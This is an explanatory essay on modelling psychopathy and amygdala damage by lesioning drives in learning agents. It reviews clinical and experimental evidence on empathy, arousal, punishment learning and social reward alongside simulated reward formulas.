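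Researchers usually switch learning off before they test a trained agent, so the reward no longer affects what the agent does. Deleting a drive at that stage would not change the agent's behavior, which an experimenter could mistake for evidence that the drive does not matter. To test the effects of damage after training, researchers have to leave learning switched on.

In *Neural Synchrony Between Socially Interacting Language Models*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had pairs of large language models play characters with their own goals, such as a seller who wants more than $400 for a television and a buyer who wants to pay less than $450. They tested whether one model's internal activity could predict the other's. Prediction was much worse when one model only read the conversation, without instructions to take part. It was also worse when the researchers paired one model's activity with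 the other's from a later turn.

Model pairs with more of this synchrony also did better in the social tasks. The researchers tested 21 pairs, but these came from only six models, so the pairs were not independent. The correlation also doesn't show whether synchrony helps the models or simply accompanies good performance. A lesion like the one in the chaser could help to distinguish these possibilities if it were compared with a sham lesion.

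Earlier work found attention heads in language models that distinguish the model's own beliefs from those of others. Removing these heads would be a lesion of social reasoning. If the model then misjudged what a character believes, it would have lost something like cognitive empathy. A drive would be harder to find and remove. The characters' goals in these role-plays are in the written instructions, so a researcher could remove a character's motive by deleting a sentence. Any general tendency of the model to be considerate comes from training and is stored in the same connections as its knowledge. If a lesion made a model callous, the researcher would still have to show that the model understood the harm it was doing.

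### The distance to a clinical comparison

None of these experiments compares a damaged agent with patients. The UCLA group hopes to study in future work whether disrupted shared activity contributes to social disorders. The review *Multi-agent game theory for precision psychiatry* suggests that autism and schizophrenia may both involve difficulty in aligning one's brain activity with another person's. If so, a general decline in the damaged chaser's social behaviour cannot show which condition it resembles, although the chaser might seem to model that shared difficulty.

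A comparison with patients would need many more tests. The researchers measured collisions, pokes, gifts of food and survival, each in agents built for the purpose. Nobody tested whether a damaged agent could tell a frightened partner from a contented one, judge whether a harm was deliberate, or treat a stranger differently from a friend. Clinicians have tested patients on such tasks.

The lesions also differ from damage to an innate circuit specified in advance. Zhang's and Jiang's teams found their targets by searching trained networks for activity related to the partner, and each new network may arrange that activity differently. Yoshida and Man specified the half-weight term in advance, but it is a single fixed number. In the formula used earlier for Byrnes's circuit, the effect of another's feelings depends on the conspecific flag, arousal and the friend-enemy value. Setting Yoshida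 and Man's weight to zero has the same effect on reward as losing any one of these three, so their agent could not show which one a patient lacks.

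## Psychopathy

An agent that can see its partner's hunger but gains nothing by relieving it only roughly models psychopathy. It resembles the popular idea of a psychopath, who knows what others feel and does not care. People with psychopathy do respond to others' feelings under some conditions, and they also have trouble with certain tasks that involve no other person. A simulated lesion would have to reproduce both patterns.

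### Diagnosis and measurement

The most widely used measure is the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised, which the psychologist Robert Hare developed for use in prisons. An assessor interviews the person, reads their records and scores 20 items from 0 to 2. Some items concern coldness and manipulation, and others an impulsive, antisocial way of life. Researchers commonly set the threshold for psychopathy at 30 points out of 40. *Facial responsiveness of psychopaths to the emotional expressions of others* estimates that about 1 per cent of the population has high levels of psychopathic traits.

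*Dimensional Assessment of Psychopathy and Its Relationship with Physiological Responses* explains that most researchers now treat psychopathy as a matter of degree, so the threshold of 30 is a convention. Two people can also reach 30 through different items, so they may not share the same underlying fault. *Diagnosing callous-unemotional personality traits by heart rate orienting responses* also criticizes the assessment because assessors infer a lack of empathy only indirectly, although clinicians regard it as one of the most typical features.

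Antisocial personality disorder is an official psychiatric diagnosis, separate from psychopathy, that depends mainly on conduct. An adult qualifies with three of seven signs, such as repeated lawbreaking, deceit and aggression, and a history of conduct problems before age 15. Lack of remorse is one of the seven, so a person can qualify without it. Roughly half of male prisoners meet these criteria, while perhaps a fifth reach the threshold for psychopathy. Byrnes suspects the diagnosis covers two groups, people with something like an anger disorder and people with unusually low bodily arousal. His theory of psychopathy concerns only the second group.

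Many studies use the Self-Report Psychopathy Scale with students or online volunteers rather than prisoners. Its short form has separate scores for affective traits (lack of empathy), interpersonal traits (manipulation), lifestyle (impulsiveness) and antisocial behaviour. Such studies are cheap and can include hundreds of people, but a high-scoring student is very different from a psychopathic offender.

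Similar traits already appear in children, according to *The anatomy of empathy*. An experimenter modelling psychopathy should therefore damage the agent before it learns.

### Feeling with others on request

People with psychopathic traits do about as well as anyone else when they are explicitly asked for another person's point of view. In a review of several studies, *Rational, emotional, or both?* reports that they do considerably worse when they are not asked.

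In 2013, Harma Meffert and colleagues scanned the brains of 18 psychopathic offenders and 26 controls while they watched films of hands, including hands being hurt, and again while they experienced similar things themselves. When the participants simply watched, the brain areas involved in their own experience responded less in the offenders than in the controls. The researchers then told everyone to feel with the people in the films, and the difference shrank markedly.

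This suggests that the offenders can share another person's pain but do not do so spontaneously. *Cognitive Empathy in Subtypes of Antisocial Individuals* calls the interpretation somewhat speculative because the evidence is purely neural. The scans also cannot show whether the offenders wanted the pain to stop, since a person can vividly imagine someone else's injury without minding that the other person is hurt.

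Lindsey Drayton and colleagues (2018) found a similar pattern in behaviour. They showed 106 male prisoners a cartoon figure in a room with dots on the walls, some of which the figure could not see. Most people take longer to report how many dots they themselves see when the figure sees a different number, which implies that they register its view without meaning to. Prisoners with higher psychopathy scores slowed less, but their own view still interfered as much as usual when they had to report what the figure saw.

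The dot task and the hand films measure different things, so neither directly replicates the other. But together they make the contrast between spontaneous and deliberate responses one of the better supported parts of the profile.

Knowledge of others' feelings is not fully intact either. In 2012 Amy Dawel and colleagues combined 26 studies with 1,376 participants and found that people with psychopathy were worse at recognising emotions in faces and voices. The impairment extended beyond fear and sadness, so it does not seem specific to distress. A simulated agent that perceives its partner's feelings slightly inaccurately would therefore match these people better than one that perceives them perfectly.

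### Punishment and moral rules

In a 2004 experiment by the psychologist James Blair and colleagues, players learned which numbers on a screen to respond to. Four of the numbers won points and four lost them, in amounts from 1 to 2,000. Psychopathic offenders responded to the winning numbers about as well as the comparison group, but they kept responding to the losing ones. Larger losses reduced these mistakes in the comparison group but not in the psychopathic group.

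According to *A neurocognitive model of early onset persistent and desistant antisocial behavior*, other studies also find poorer learning from punishment, particularly in people with callous traits. But in 1986 Joseph Newman and David Kosson found poorer learning in psychopathic offenders when a task let them both win and lose, and not when they could only lose. Psychopathic offenders therefore seem able to learn from punishment when they aren't also pursuing a reward.

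Byrnes has doubts about calling such results a deficit, because the players may not have cared much about points or may have enjoyed taking risks. He prefers to think of dials on unusual settings, which in a lesion simulation would mean changing a circuit's gain rather than removing the circuit.

Another part of the traditional profile has held up less well. Children as young as three say that talking in class would be acceptable if the teacher allowed it, but that hitting would still be wrong. Psychologists call this the moral/conventional distinction. In 1995 Blair tested ten psychopathic offenders and ten others, and the psychopathic group failed to make the distinction. *Psychopaths and blame* points out that these offenders tended to say that nothing was acceptable whatever the authorities allowed, whereas one would expect a callous person to treat hitting as a mere breach of rules.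 The offenders may have been trying to look reformed.

Eyal Aharoni and colleagues (2012) tested 109 prisoners with a forced choice, which made it harder to look virtuous by condemning everything. The total psychopathy score did not predict how well the prisoners distinguished moral from conventional wrongs, although IQ and some parts of the score did. This much larger study, with its better format, leaves little reason to require a damaged agent to fail the test.

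Moral judgement may still differ in other ways. *Beyond Trolleyology* describes an online study that asked some people what they personally found acceptable and others what society would accept. The answers suggested that psychopathic traits are associated with differences in both judgements. *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm* argues that standard moral dilemmas fail to detect the problem because people can answer them from abstract principles, without feeling anything about the victim's distress.

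### Three possible lesions

Many animals stop attacking when an opponent shows submission, and Blair proposed that human distress works in a similar way. A child who makes another child cry finds the crying unpleasant, and so learns to avoid causing it. In Blair's account, this response is missing or weak in psychopathy, so the child never learns to avoid causing distress. In the formula from the second section, social reward = C × A × F × P, Blair's lesion would set P to zero whenever the other person is in distress and leave it unchanged when they are happy.

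Newman attributed psychopathy to a problem with attention, in which people pursuing a goal fail to take in information outside it, including signs of danger and other people's feelings. Newman and colleagues (2010) tested this with 125 prisoners by warning them of possible electric shocks and measuring how strongly a sudden noise startled them, since fear normally strengthens the startle. Prisoners with high psychopathy scores showed a normal increase when their task required them to watch for the warning, and a smaller one when the task directed their attention elsewhere. A lesion simulating this would set C to zero whenever the agent is busy with something else. It would also have to block non-social warnings, which the formula does not include.

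In Byrnes's theory, low physiological arousal is the root cause of psychopathy, so his lesion lowers arousal (A). Arousal multiplies the whole compassion / spite circuit, so lowering it weakens both Sympathy Reward, which people get when a friend feels good, and Approval Reward, which they get when a friend feels good about them. Hunger and most other innate drives do not pass through this circuit, so they keep their normal strength.

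The table gives the reward each agent would receive, using the friend from earlier (F = 0.5), whose distress is −0.8 and delight is 0.8. Neither Blair nor Newman wrote an equation, so their columns are rough translations of their theories.

| Event | Intact | Blair | Newman | Byrnes (A = 0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relief of a friend's distress, agent idle | 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.12 |
| Relief of a friend's distress, agent busy | 0.40 | 0 | 0 | 0.12 |
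| A friend's delight, agent idle | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.12 |
| A friend's delight with the agent itself, agent idle | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.12 |
| Loss of points while pursuing a reward | Normal effect | Normal effect | Little effect | Normal effect |

Newman's account is best at explaining the effect of instructions and the way punishment learning depends on the task. It explains less well how a person can harm someone while paying full attention to the victim. Blair later widened his theory to cover learning about punishment in general. The wider theory fits the evidence on lost points better but is harder to distinguish from its rivals.

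The last row is hard for Byrnes to explain. If only the social circuit is weak, people with psychopathy should learn from lost points as well as anyone. He suggests elsewhere that they find unpleasant things in general less unpleasant, which would explain the result. But then the lesion would affect more than social rewards, and he would have to say which other drives are involved.

Low arousal might also produce the inattention that Newman describes. Byrnes suggests that most people gradually acquire a habit of thinking about other minds because it feels good, and that people with psychopathy never acquire it because it doesn't feel good to them. Suppose an agent has a friend who is usually delighted, and watching the friend means forgoing a reward of 0.2 elsewhere. The intact agent gets 0.4 from watching, so it keeps watching. With A at 0.3, the agent gets only 0.12, so it learns to look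 elsewhere. It could still report the friend's feelings if an experimenter made it look, much as the prisoners could report what the cartoon figure saw.

An experimenter could distinguish the two explanations by directing the agent's attention to a friend in distress and then measuring how much it will give up to help. Newman's agent should then give up as much as a healthy one, up to 0.4, while Byrnes's agent should give up no more than 0.12. The same test could be run with people, and it would go beyond Meffert's scans by measuring whether instructed empathy changes their behavior.

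### Evidence on arousal

An old idea links antisocial behaviour to low arousal at rest. One version holds that under-aroused people seek excitement to reach a comfortable level, and another that low arousal is a sign of fearlessness. *No Association Between Autonomic Functioning and Psychopathy and Aggression* describes both and found no link in a group of young adults with multiple problems.

Larger bodies of evidence are mixed. *Born this way?* describes Michael Lorber's analysis of 95 studies, which linked psychopathy to low skin conductance, a measure of sweating, both at rest and during tasks. Skin conductance also changed less in response to events. Heart rate showed no such pattern. A later analysis of 114 studies by Jill Portnoy and David Farrington did link low resting heart rate to antisocial behaviour, but the results varied significantly with the kind of behaviour measured, so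 one cannot assume the link holds for psychopathy.

Resting arousal may be the wrong measurement for Byrnes's circuit, which depends on brief jumps in arousal. Someone could have a normal heart rate in a quiet room and hardly react when a friend bursts into tears. *Born this way?* includes a proposal that people with psychopathy have typical arousal at rest but dampened arousal under stress. Lorber's finding about skin conductance responses supports it.

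Recent results on brief reactions are less encouraging. *Arousal, interindividual differences and temporal binding a psychophysiological study* measured how people's pupils changed after a procedure meant to arouse them. The change depended very little on psychopathy scores, with an effect size of −0.042 (psychologists usually call 0.2 small). Evidence for reduced fear in children with psychopathic traits is also inconsistent, according to *Skin Conductance Responses to a Discrete Threat in Virtual Reality*.

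In 1997 Blair and colleagues showed pictures to 18 psychopathic offenders and 18 others. The psychopathic group sweated less than the others at pictures of people in distress, but about the same amount at threatening pictures. General under-arousal should have reduced both responses, so this result favours Blair's lesion over Byrnes's. But with 18 people per group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest difference in the response to threats.

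Byrnes's explanation of psychopathy also conflicts with his preferred view that arousal amplifies everything good or bad. On that view, a person with low arousal would care less about food and money too, and would seem more apathetic than callous. The explanation works only if arousal has a special role in social reward. In the pupil study, people with high psychopathy scores responded to sexual material as much as anyone else, which is a little evidence that non-social drives stay strong.

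### The desire for admiration

Byrnes's theory makes the riskier prediction that people who care little about a friend's pleasure should also care little about a friend's good opinion. Byrnes says sociopaths have very weak or no Approval Reward.

Byrnes finds support in an observation by the psychologist Martha Stout, who regards frequent appeals for pity as a sign of sociopathy. He attributes most people's dislike of looking pitiful to Approval Reward. A person without that reward can seek pity whenever it is useful, without minding how it looks. This explanation rests on clinical impressions, and a person who badly wanted admiration might still ask for pity if it worked.

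Foulkes, McCrory and colleagues (2014) ran a more direct test in *Inverted Social Reward*. They gave 505 online volunteers the psychopathy scale and a questionnaire about what they enjoy in dealing with other people, then repeated the study with 110 men at University College London. The table shows how the total psychopathy score correlated with three kinds of enjoyment, where 0 means no relation and 1 or −1 a perfect one.

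| Enjoyment of | Online volunteers | Men in London |
|---|---|---|
| Being cruel or using others | 0.70 | 0.58 |
| Being kind and fair | −0.45 | −0.19 (not significant) |
| Receiving admiration | 0.05 (not significant) | 0.12 (not significant) |

If one weak signal reduced all social rewards, people with more psychopathic traits should enjoy both kindness and admiration less. In the larger sample, their enjoyment of kindness was clearly lower, but their enjoyment of admiration was not. Even the affective score, which covers the lack of empathy Byrnes wants to explain, had a correlation of only 0.01 with enjoyment of admiration.

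Byrnes might appeal to his guess that people with low arousal keep more of the wish to be liked than of compassion. That would explain a smaller drop in admiration than in kindness, but it would not explain why admiration doesn't drop at all. The guess also fits poorly with his claim that sociopaths have little or no Approval Reward.

Foulkes and colleagues also speculate that admiration has a special value for manipulative people, but the evidence for this is thin. The correlation between admiration and interpersonal traits was 0.10 in the first sample, where it was no longer significant after adjusting for age, and 0.21 in the second. The men in London also pressed a key to earn either pound signs or Facebook "Like" symbols, and those with more interpersonal traits were faster for Likes relative to pound signs. But these traits predicted only the difference in speed between the two tasks,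 not speed in either one, and neither symbol was worth anything.

*Climbing the Dark Ladder* (Mahadevan and Jordan, 2025) reports two studies with 591 American adults that separated the desire for status, meaning respect and admiration, from the desire for inclusion, meaning being liked and accepted. People with higher psychopathy scores wanted more status, with standardised coefficients of 0.29 and 0.33 after allowing for the desire for inclusion. They showed no clear tendency to want inclusion more or less than others did. Those coefficients, after allowing for the desire for status, were 0.02 and −0.08, and neither was distinguishable from zero.

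Byrnes responds to the point that sociopaths often seek high rank by dividing rank into prestige, which others give freely, and dominance, which rests on fear. He thinks prestige-seeking comes mainly from Approval Reward and is very weak in the central type of sociopath. Dominance-seeking, in his view, comes from a separate drive to feel feared, which may be strong in some of them. The distinction is reasonable, but it does not explain Mahadevan and Jordan's result, because their questionnaire items concern respect and admiration, for example "Having the respect of others is essential to me."

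Byrnes also allows that a person may seek prestige as a means to something else. In line with this, Foulkes and colleagues cite a finding that people with psychopathic traits report more public good deeds than others and fewer anonymous ones. But someone who simply enjoyed applause would do the same. A better test would offer admiration from an audience that the person will never meet again and that can do nothing for them. In a simulation, an agent that used approval as a tool should lose interest in such an audience once it learned that the admiration led to nothing else, while an agent with intact Approval Reward should keep performing.

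Byrnes could also defend his theory by pointing to narcissism. People with psychopathic traits also tend to be narcissistic, and narcissistic people want status. Mahadevan and Jordan report correlations that allow an estimate of the link between psychopathy and desire for status when narcissism is held constant. The link falls from 0.30 to 0.04 in the first study and from 0.29 to −0.03 in the second, so the desire for status may be tied to narcissism rather than callousness. This would remove the evidence against Byrnes's theory but wouldn't confirm it, because the theory predicts less desire for admiration than usual. Grandiosity is also part of Hare's checklist, so controlling for narcissism may remove some of psychopathy itself.

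### Weak feeling or reversed feeling

The strongest correlation in Foulkes's study is between psychopathic traits and enjoyment of cruelty. This seems to contradict any theory that psychopathy involves weak feeling, since someone with low arousal should enjoy another person's misery less, whether that person is a friend or an enemy. Foulkes and colleagues call the pattern "inverted" social reward, which suggests that the response to others has changed sign.

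The data do not establish an inversion. The negative correlation with enjoyment of kindness means that people with more psychopathic traits enjoy kindness less than others do, but they may still enjoy it somewhat. The correlation with enjoyment of cruelty may partly come from overlap between the scales, because the psychopathy scale measures manipulation and the enjoyment scale includes using others for personal gain.

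A gain change can also make cruelty enjoyable without reversing anything. Suppose that embarrassing a friend gives an agent a thrill worth 0.2 and causes the friend distress of −0.8. For the intact agent, the total is 0.2 − 0.4 = −0.2, so it dislikes the experience. With A at 0.3, the total is 0.2 − 0.12 = 0.08. The damaged agent enjoys embarrassing its friend, although it still finds the friend's distress slightly unpleasant. The thrill could come from power or from relief of boredom. Foulkes and colleagues say the pleasure may come from control rather than from the victim's pain.

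If the lesion had instead changed F from 0.5 to −0.5, the total would be 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.6. The two agents differ most when cruelty brings no thrill and requires some effort. The agent with low arousal then has no reason to hurt anyone, but the agent with the reversed value will do so even if the effort subtracts up to 0.4 from the total.

Erin Buckels and colleagues ran a similar test on people in 2013. When hurting an innocent stranger was easy, people with psychopathic traits did it more than others. When participants first had to work for the opportunity, only those who scored high on a separate measure of sadism were willing. These results fit a gain change in psychopathy and something closer to a sign flip in sadism, though a single laboratory study is not enough to confirm this.

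A sign flip also fits the evidence on admiration poorly. With F at −0.5, a friend's delight with the agent would be worth −0.4, so the agent would try to be disliked. Neither Foulkes's participants nor Mahadevan and Jordan's show this tendency. Weak feeling is therefore the better candidate for psychopathy in general, even if some people with psychopathic traits are also sadistic.

### Learning models fitted to people

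Some researchers work in the opposite direction from a simulated lesion. They record a person's choices in a game, then search for the settings that make a learning model's choices match that person's as closely as possible. *Psychopathy-related traits and the use of reward and social information* (Brazil, Hunt and colleagues, 2013) is an early example. The settings can reveal differences that don't show in the final score.

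Oba, Katahira and Ohira (2019), in *The Effect of Reduced Learning Ability on Avoidance in Psychopathy*, fitted such models to 43 students and then to 55 more. Students with high and low psychopathic traits performed equally well. But in the part of the game with losses, those with high traits learned less from outcomes that were better than expected, such as avoiding a loss. A player with a lower learning rate for these outcomes is slower to discover that an action is safe. If a player expects to lose 10 points and loses none, a learning rate of 0.3 changes the expectation to −7, while a rate of 0.1 changes it only to −9.

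A person who learns from punishment at the usual speed but minds it less is easy to confuse with one who learns from it slowly. Suppose each wrong action brings a punishment of −1. One agent feels the full punishment but has a learning rate of 0.1, and the other feels half of it and has a learning rate of 0.2. After one punishment, both value the action at −0.1, so a short experiment could not tell them apart. After 20, the slow learner has reached −0.88 and the less sensitive agent has levelled off near −0.5. Byrnes's theory concerns how much things matter, so it predicts reduced sensitivity rather than slow learning, at least for social punishments such as a friend's anger.

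The most recent of these studies, *Dissecting how psychopathic traits are linked to learning in different contexts* (Driessen, Diaconescu and colleagues, 2025), examined how 86 Dutch adults learned from another person. They bet on whether the next card would be blue or green, and before each bet a man in a video recommended a colour. The winning colour and the man's honesty changed independently, each steady in some phases and unstable in others.

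People with more psychopathic traits followed the advice as often as others and bet as much. They did worse when the adviser's honesty was unstable (a correlation of −0.24 with the total score), but not significantly worse when the colours were unstable. The fitted model has one level for how trustworthy the adviser seems and another for how quickly that is changing. In people with more antisocial traits, the link between these levels was weaker for the adviser (a correlation of −0.24), but not for the cards. They seem to have been slower to notice when an adviser became unreliable, or reliable again.

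The contrast between people and cards is uncertain because Driessen and colleagues could have missed a real relation for the cards. When they simulated players with known settings and fitted the model to them, the recovered link correlated with the true one at 0.76 for the adviser but only 0.39 for the cards. The fit scores they report are also slightly better for a simpler model without this link, although they describe the fuller model as performing slightly better. Finally, the association was with antisocial behaviour, whereas a social-drive lesion is supposed to explain lack of empathy.

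This whole line of work has trouble distinguishing psychopathy from other traits. *Aggressive and psychopathic traits*, a study of how people learn to expect hostility, found that the two kinds of trait were associated with learning in similar ways. An agent that reproduced the pattern might therefore model aggression rather than psychopathy.

The two approaches would be more useful together. An experimenter could have a lesioned agent play the card game, fit Driessen's model to its choices and compare the fitted settings with those of people. If only A is low, an agent damaged after learning should judge the adviser normally, because the game's reward is points, not anyone's happiness. An agent damaged before learning might do worse because it would have attended less to people. Only the second result would suggest that weak social reward can produce the learning difference Driessen and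 colleagues found.

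## Amygdala damage

Many researchers suspect that a faulty amygdala contributes to psychopathy. Studying people with amygdala damage is one way to check this, and brain scans show where the damage is, which should make it easier to simulate. But these patients have not all lost the same parts of the amygdala, and those with partial damage are in some ways the opposite of those with nearly complete damage.

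### The disease and the patients

The basolateral part of the amygdala resembles cortex and helps an animal learn what sights and sounds mean for it. The central part is more like the striatum and sends signals to the brainstem that help produce reactions such as freezing and startling.

Infections that destroy the amygdala usually harm neighbouring areas too. Urbach-Wiethe disease, an inherited disorder that thickens the skin and makes the voice hoarse, can be much more selective. In many patients, it slowly fills the amygdala with calcium. Knowable Magazine's *A social compass in the brain* puts the number of known cases at a little over 100 worldwide. The largest cluster is in Namaqualand, a dry region of South Africa, where the disease goes back to a brother and sister who arrived from Cologne in the 1600s.

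Most of the evidence comes from three sets of patients. S.M. is an American woman who has lost nearly all of both amygdalae. AM and BG are German identical twins with almost as much damage. BG has lost all of the basolateral part, but *Acceleration of inferred neural responses to oddball targets* reports that pieces of the central part survive. The third set is a few South African women who have lost only the basolateral part.

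Staniloiu and Markowitsch (2023), in *How can key findings from patients with Urbach-Wiethe Disease*, describe a 19-year-old man who has the disease but shows no significant calcium in his brain. Unlike a surgical lesion, the amygdala damage can therefore develop gradually, while a person is still learning about other people. A lesion made before or after training would not reproduce this, but an experimenter could weaken the component a little at a time while the agent learns.

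### What S.M. lost and kept

In 1994 Ralph Adolphs, Antonio Damasio and their colleagues reported that S.M. did not recognise fear in photographs of faces. *A review of neuroimaging studies of race-related prejudice* says she could draw happy, sad, angry and disgusted faces but not a frightened one. One explanation was that people need the amygdala to learn what fear looks like, but not to remember it. This would fit the review's observation that people who lose the amygdala later in life recognise frightened faces normally.

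Adolphs's group weakened this explanation in 2005. Fear shows mainly in wide-open eyes, and S.M. hardly looked at the eyes. When the experimenters told her to look at them, she recognised fear as well as healthy people did, but she stopped looking at them once the reminders ended. She evidently knew what fear looks like but did not look where it shows. A lesioned agent that misreads its partner's distress could likewise be missing the relevant cues while still correctly interpreting those it detects.

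Not all other patients share the deficit. *Evidence for mirror systems in emotions* reports that half of the known patients with amygdala lesions recognise fear normally. One of the German twins also does, but her sister, who has the same genes and similar damage, does not. Bach, Hurlemann and Dolan (2013), in *Unimpaired discrimination of fearful prosody after amygdala lesion*, found that both twins recognise emotions in voices normally and are better than usual at telling a frightened voice from a neutral one. An agent that lost all knowledge of others' fear would not match any of these women.

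Amygdala damage impairs judgements of strangers more consistently. *Amygdala Represents Diverse Forms of Intangible Knowledge* describes a 1998 study in which Adolphs and colleagues asked three patients with damage on both sides to rate photographs of unfamiliar people. All three rated the strangers as more trustworthy and approachable than healthy people did, especially the strangers healthy people trusted least. The patients judged people normally from written descriptions, so they still knew what makes someone untrustworthy.

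S.M. also lets people come unusually close. In 2009 Daniel Kennedy and colleagues asked her to stand at the distance from an experimenter that felt most comfortable. She chose about 34 centimetres, compared with an average of 76 centimetres for 20 healthy people, and was at ease even nose to nose, though she understood that other people want more room.

S.M. is best known for her lack of fear. She had often told the researchers that she hated snakes and spiders and tried to avoid them. But Knowable Magazine recounts that when they took her to an exotic pet store, she held and stroked a snake for three minutes, and the researchers had to stop her from touching more dangerous ones. A haunted house and a series of horror films did not frighten her either. Justin Feinstein and colleagues published these observations in 2011. They concern only one person, but they cover many different situations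 that could have frightened her.

Feinstein and colleagues did frighten S.M. in 2013, by having her and the twins take a breath of air containing 35 per cent carbon dioxide, which produces a feeling of suffocation. All three had panic attacks, compared with 3 of 12 healthy people. Healthy people who had panicked tended to grow tense before a breath, but the patients did not.

The same gap appears when patients learn new fears. *Interplay of Amygdala and Cingulate Plasticity in Emotional Fear* describes a patient with complete amygdala damage who had severe difficulty learning to fear a sight or sound that came before something unpleasant. In a 1995 experiment by Antoine Bechara and colleagues, S.M. could say which colours came before a loud horn, but her skin did not react to those colours.

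### Damage to the basolateral part

Jack van Honk and his colleagues found high rates of anxiety and strong reactions to threat in the South African patients, whom they had expected to resemble S.M. The women looked longer than healthy people at the eyes of frightened faces, and recognised fear better. They also had trouble ignoring a threatening posture when asked to judge the face, according to *The role of human basolateral amygdala in ambiguous social threat perception*.

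Findings from the German twins again suggest the opposite. Healthy people find an angry face in a crowd faster than a happy one, but Bach, Hurlemann and Dolan (2015), in *Impaired threat prioritisation after selective bilateral amygdala lesions*, compared the twins with 16 healthy people and found the reverse in the twins. *Amygdala Lesions Reduce Anxiety-like Behavior in a Human Benzodiazepine-Sensitive Approach–Avoidance Conflict Test* reports that the twins also behaved less anxiously than 17 healthy women in a game that set reward against danger.

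*The Basolateral Amygdala Is Essential for Rapid Escape* (Terburg, Scheggia and colleagues, 2018) suggests why partial damage might increase fear. Five of the South African women and 14 healthy people watched pictures that "attacked" by suddenly growing on the screen. They could prevent an electric shock by pressing a button fast enough. Some attacks were easy to escape, some were impossible to escape, and the researchers adjusted the rest so that each person escaped about half of those. While the participants waited, a burst of noise made them blink, and the strength of the blink showed how startled they were.

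Healthy people startled less when they had a chance to escape than when they had none, but the patients startled just as strongly in both cases. In rats, temporarily silencing the basolateral amygdala made them freeze more and escape less when the threat was close but avoidable. Terburg and colleagues conclude that the basolateral amygdala acts through the central amygdala to hold back freezing and startle when action could still help.

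This could make partial and complete damage look like opposites. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the central part drives the startle with a strength of 0.6 and the basolateral part reduces that strength by 0.4.

| Damage | Strength of startle |
|---|---|
| None | 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 |
| Basolateral part only | 0.6 |
| Both parts | 0 |

An experimenter extrapolating from the small lesion would expect the larger one to make the agent even more nervous. But the real basolateral part does more than restrain fear. People who have lost it react strongly to threats they already recognise, but Klumpers, Morgan and colleagues (2014), in *Impaired acquisition of classically conditioned fear-potentiated startle reflexes in humans*, found that they have trouble learning new fears.

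This account could explain the difference between the groups, but other causes are possible. The South African women carry a mutation that researchers have not found on other continents, and they live in a poor rural area. Studies of the women compare them with healthy neighbours, which controls for upbringing within each study but not for differences between the women and S.M. or the twins.

### Money, strangers and friends

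Van Honk, Eisenegger and colleagues (2013), in *Generous economic investments after basolateral amygdala damage*, gave the women money to invest with a stranger, who could return some of the proceeds or keep everything. The women invested nearly twice as much as healthy people. They neither expected to get more back nor considered people more trustworthy, so the researchers inferred that they were being generous rather than gullible.

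Only three patients took part in that game. In *The human basolateral amygdala is indispensable for social experiential learning*, Rosenberger, Eisenegger and colleagues (2019) tested five patients and 17 healthy women over 52 rounds, and this time the patients were not especially generous. In each round, the player invested between 1 and 10 units with one of two partners. The investment tripled, and the partner returned some of it. One partner always returned at least as much as the player had invested, and the other never returned more than that.

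Healthy players came to invest more with the generous partner, averaging 7.51 units compared with 4.14 for the selfish one. The patients averaged 5.33 and 5.15 respectively, and showed no clear sign of learning. Yet when asked to rate their trust in each partner from 0 to 100, the patients gave the generous partner an average of 63 and the selfish one 35. They may have known which partner was selfish without using that knowledge when they invested, but the evidence is weak because there were only five patients and their ratings varied widely.

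Rosenberger and colleagues call the learning problem specific to social situations, but the women also had trouble learning from losses in the control task, which involved no other person. In that task they bought raffle tickets, and they did learn from wins, buying more from a box that paid well. But their purchases from a losing box rose from 4.6 tickets in the first round to 7.6 in the last, while those of healthy women fell from 7.7 to 2.2.

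A third game produced the opposite of the first result. Kalenscher, Lüpken and colleagues (2025), in *Steeper social discounting after human basolateral amygdala damage*, asked five patients and 16 healthy people to name eight people, from the person closest to them to a stranger in the street, and to share money with each. Everyone gave less to more distant people, but the patients' gifts fell more steeply and were smaller overall. Differences in empathy, personality and number of friends did not explain the result.

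One of the five patients gave little even to her closest friend, according to a first-hand account in Scientific American's *How a Tiny Brain Region Guides Generosity*. With so few patients, her results could explain much of the group's lower average. They are unlikely to explain the steeper fall in giving as social distance increases, because someone who gives little to everybody has a nearly flat curve.

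Starting in November 2025, the researchers tested effort instead of sharing by having the women squeeze a handle to earn money for people at different social distances. Healthy people squeeze much harder for those they love than for strangers, but the patients squeezed equally hard for both. This result is unpublished, and Knowable Magazine gives no figures for it.

Tobias Kalenscher proposes that the women cannot weigh their own benefit against someone else's. Dividing money required this weighing much more than squeezing a handle did, although squeezing takes some effort. The idea fits the results of all the games, but it would also fit several other outcomes, because it does not predict whether a person who cannot weigh two interests will give too much or too little. Elizabeth Phelps, a Harvard psychologist outside the project, finds the emerging theory intriguing but not yet entirely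 convincing.

### Monkeys injured as adults and as infants

Researchers can control the timing of an injury in monkeys but not in humans. In 2001 Nathan Emery, David Amaral and colleagues reported on rhesus monkeys that had grown up normally before losing the amygdala as adults. These monkeys were friendlier and less cautious than usual when paired with other monkeys, especially in early encounters. Their reduced caution resembles S.M.'s with strangers.

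Amaral's group also operated on monkeys at two weeks of age, including those that Bauman and colleagues found to have an ordinary social repertoire. According to *Altered Amygdala Development and Fear Processing in Prematurely Born Infants*, monkeys with early lesions were more afraid than usual of other monkeys, while those with adult lesions showed no social fear. Both groups were less afraid than usual of threatening objects. The early-lesion monkeys showed their social fear by grimacing and screaming more than usual.

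Isolation does not explain this fear. *Life and Death of Immature Neurons* reports that infants in the longer study grew up with their mothers, in groups of six mother-infant pairs and an adult male. Amaral's group concluded that the amygdala helps an animal identify danger but is not essential for social behaviour itself.

An agent could reproduce the pattern if it began life wary of other agents, learned that most are harmless, and copied that lesson to another component as it grew up. Suppose a stranger causes an innate alarm of 0.5, and experience teaches a predictor to subtract 0.4. If the experimenter deletes the predictor before training, the alarm stays at 0.5. Without the copy, deleting the predictor from an adult would also return the alarm to 0.5, but the adult monkeys did not become fearful. Nothing in Byrnes's account requires the agent to copy the lesson.

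Early damage can also have milder effects than late damage. *Neonatal lesions of orbital frontal areas 11/13 in monkeys alter goal-directed behavior* notes that monkeys with neonatal amygdala lesions learned to fear a signal only slightly more slowly than other monkeys, whereas S.M. hardly learned such fears. Perhaps other regions take over when the damage comes early enough.

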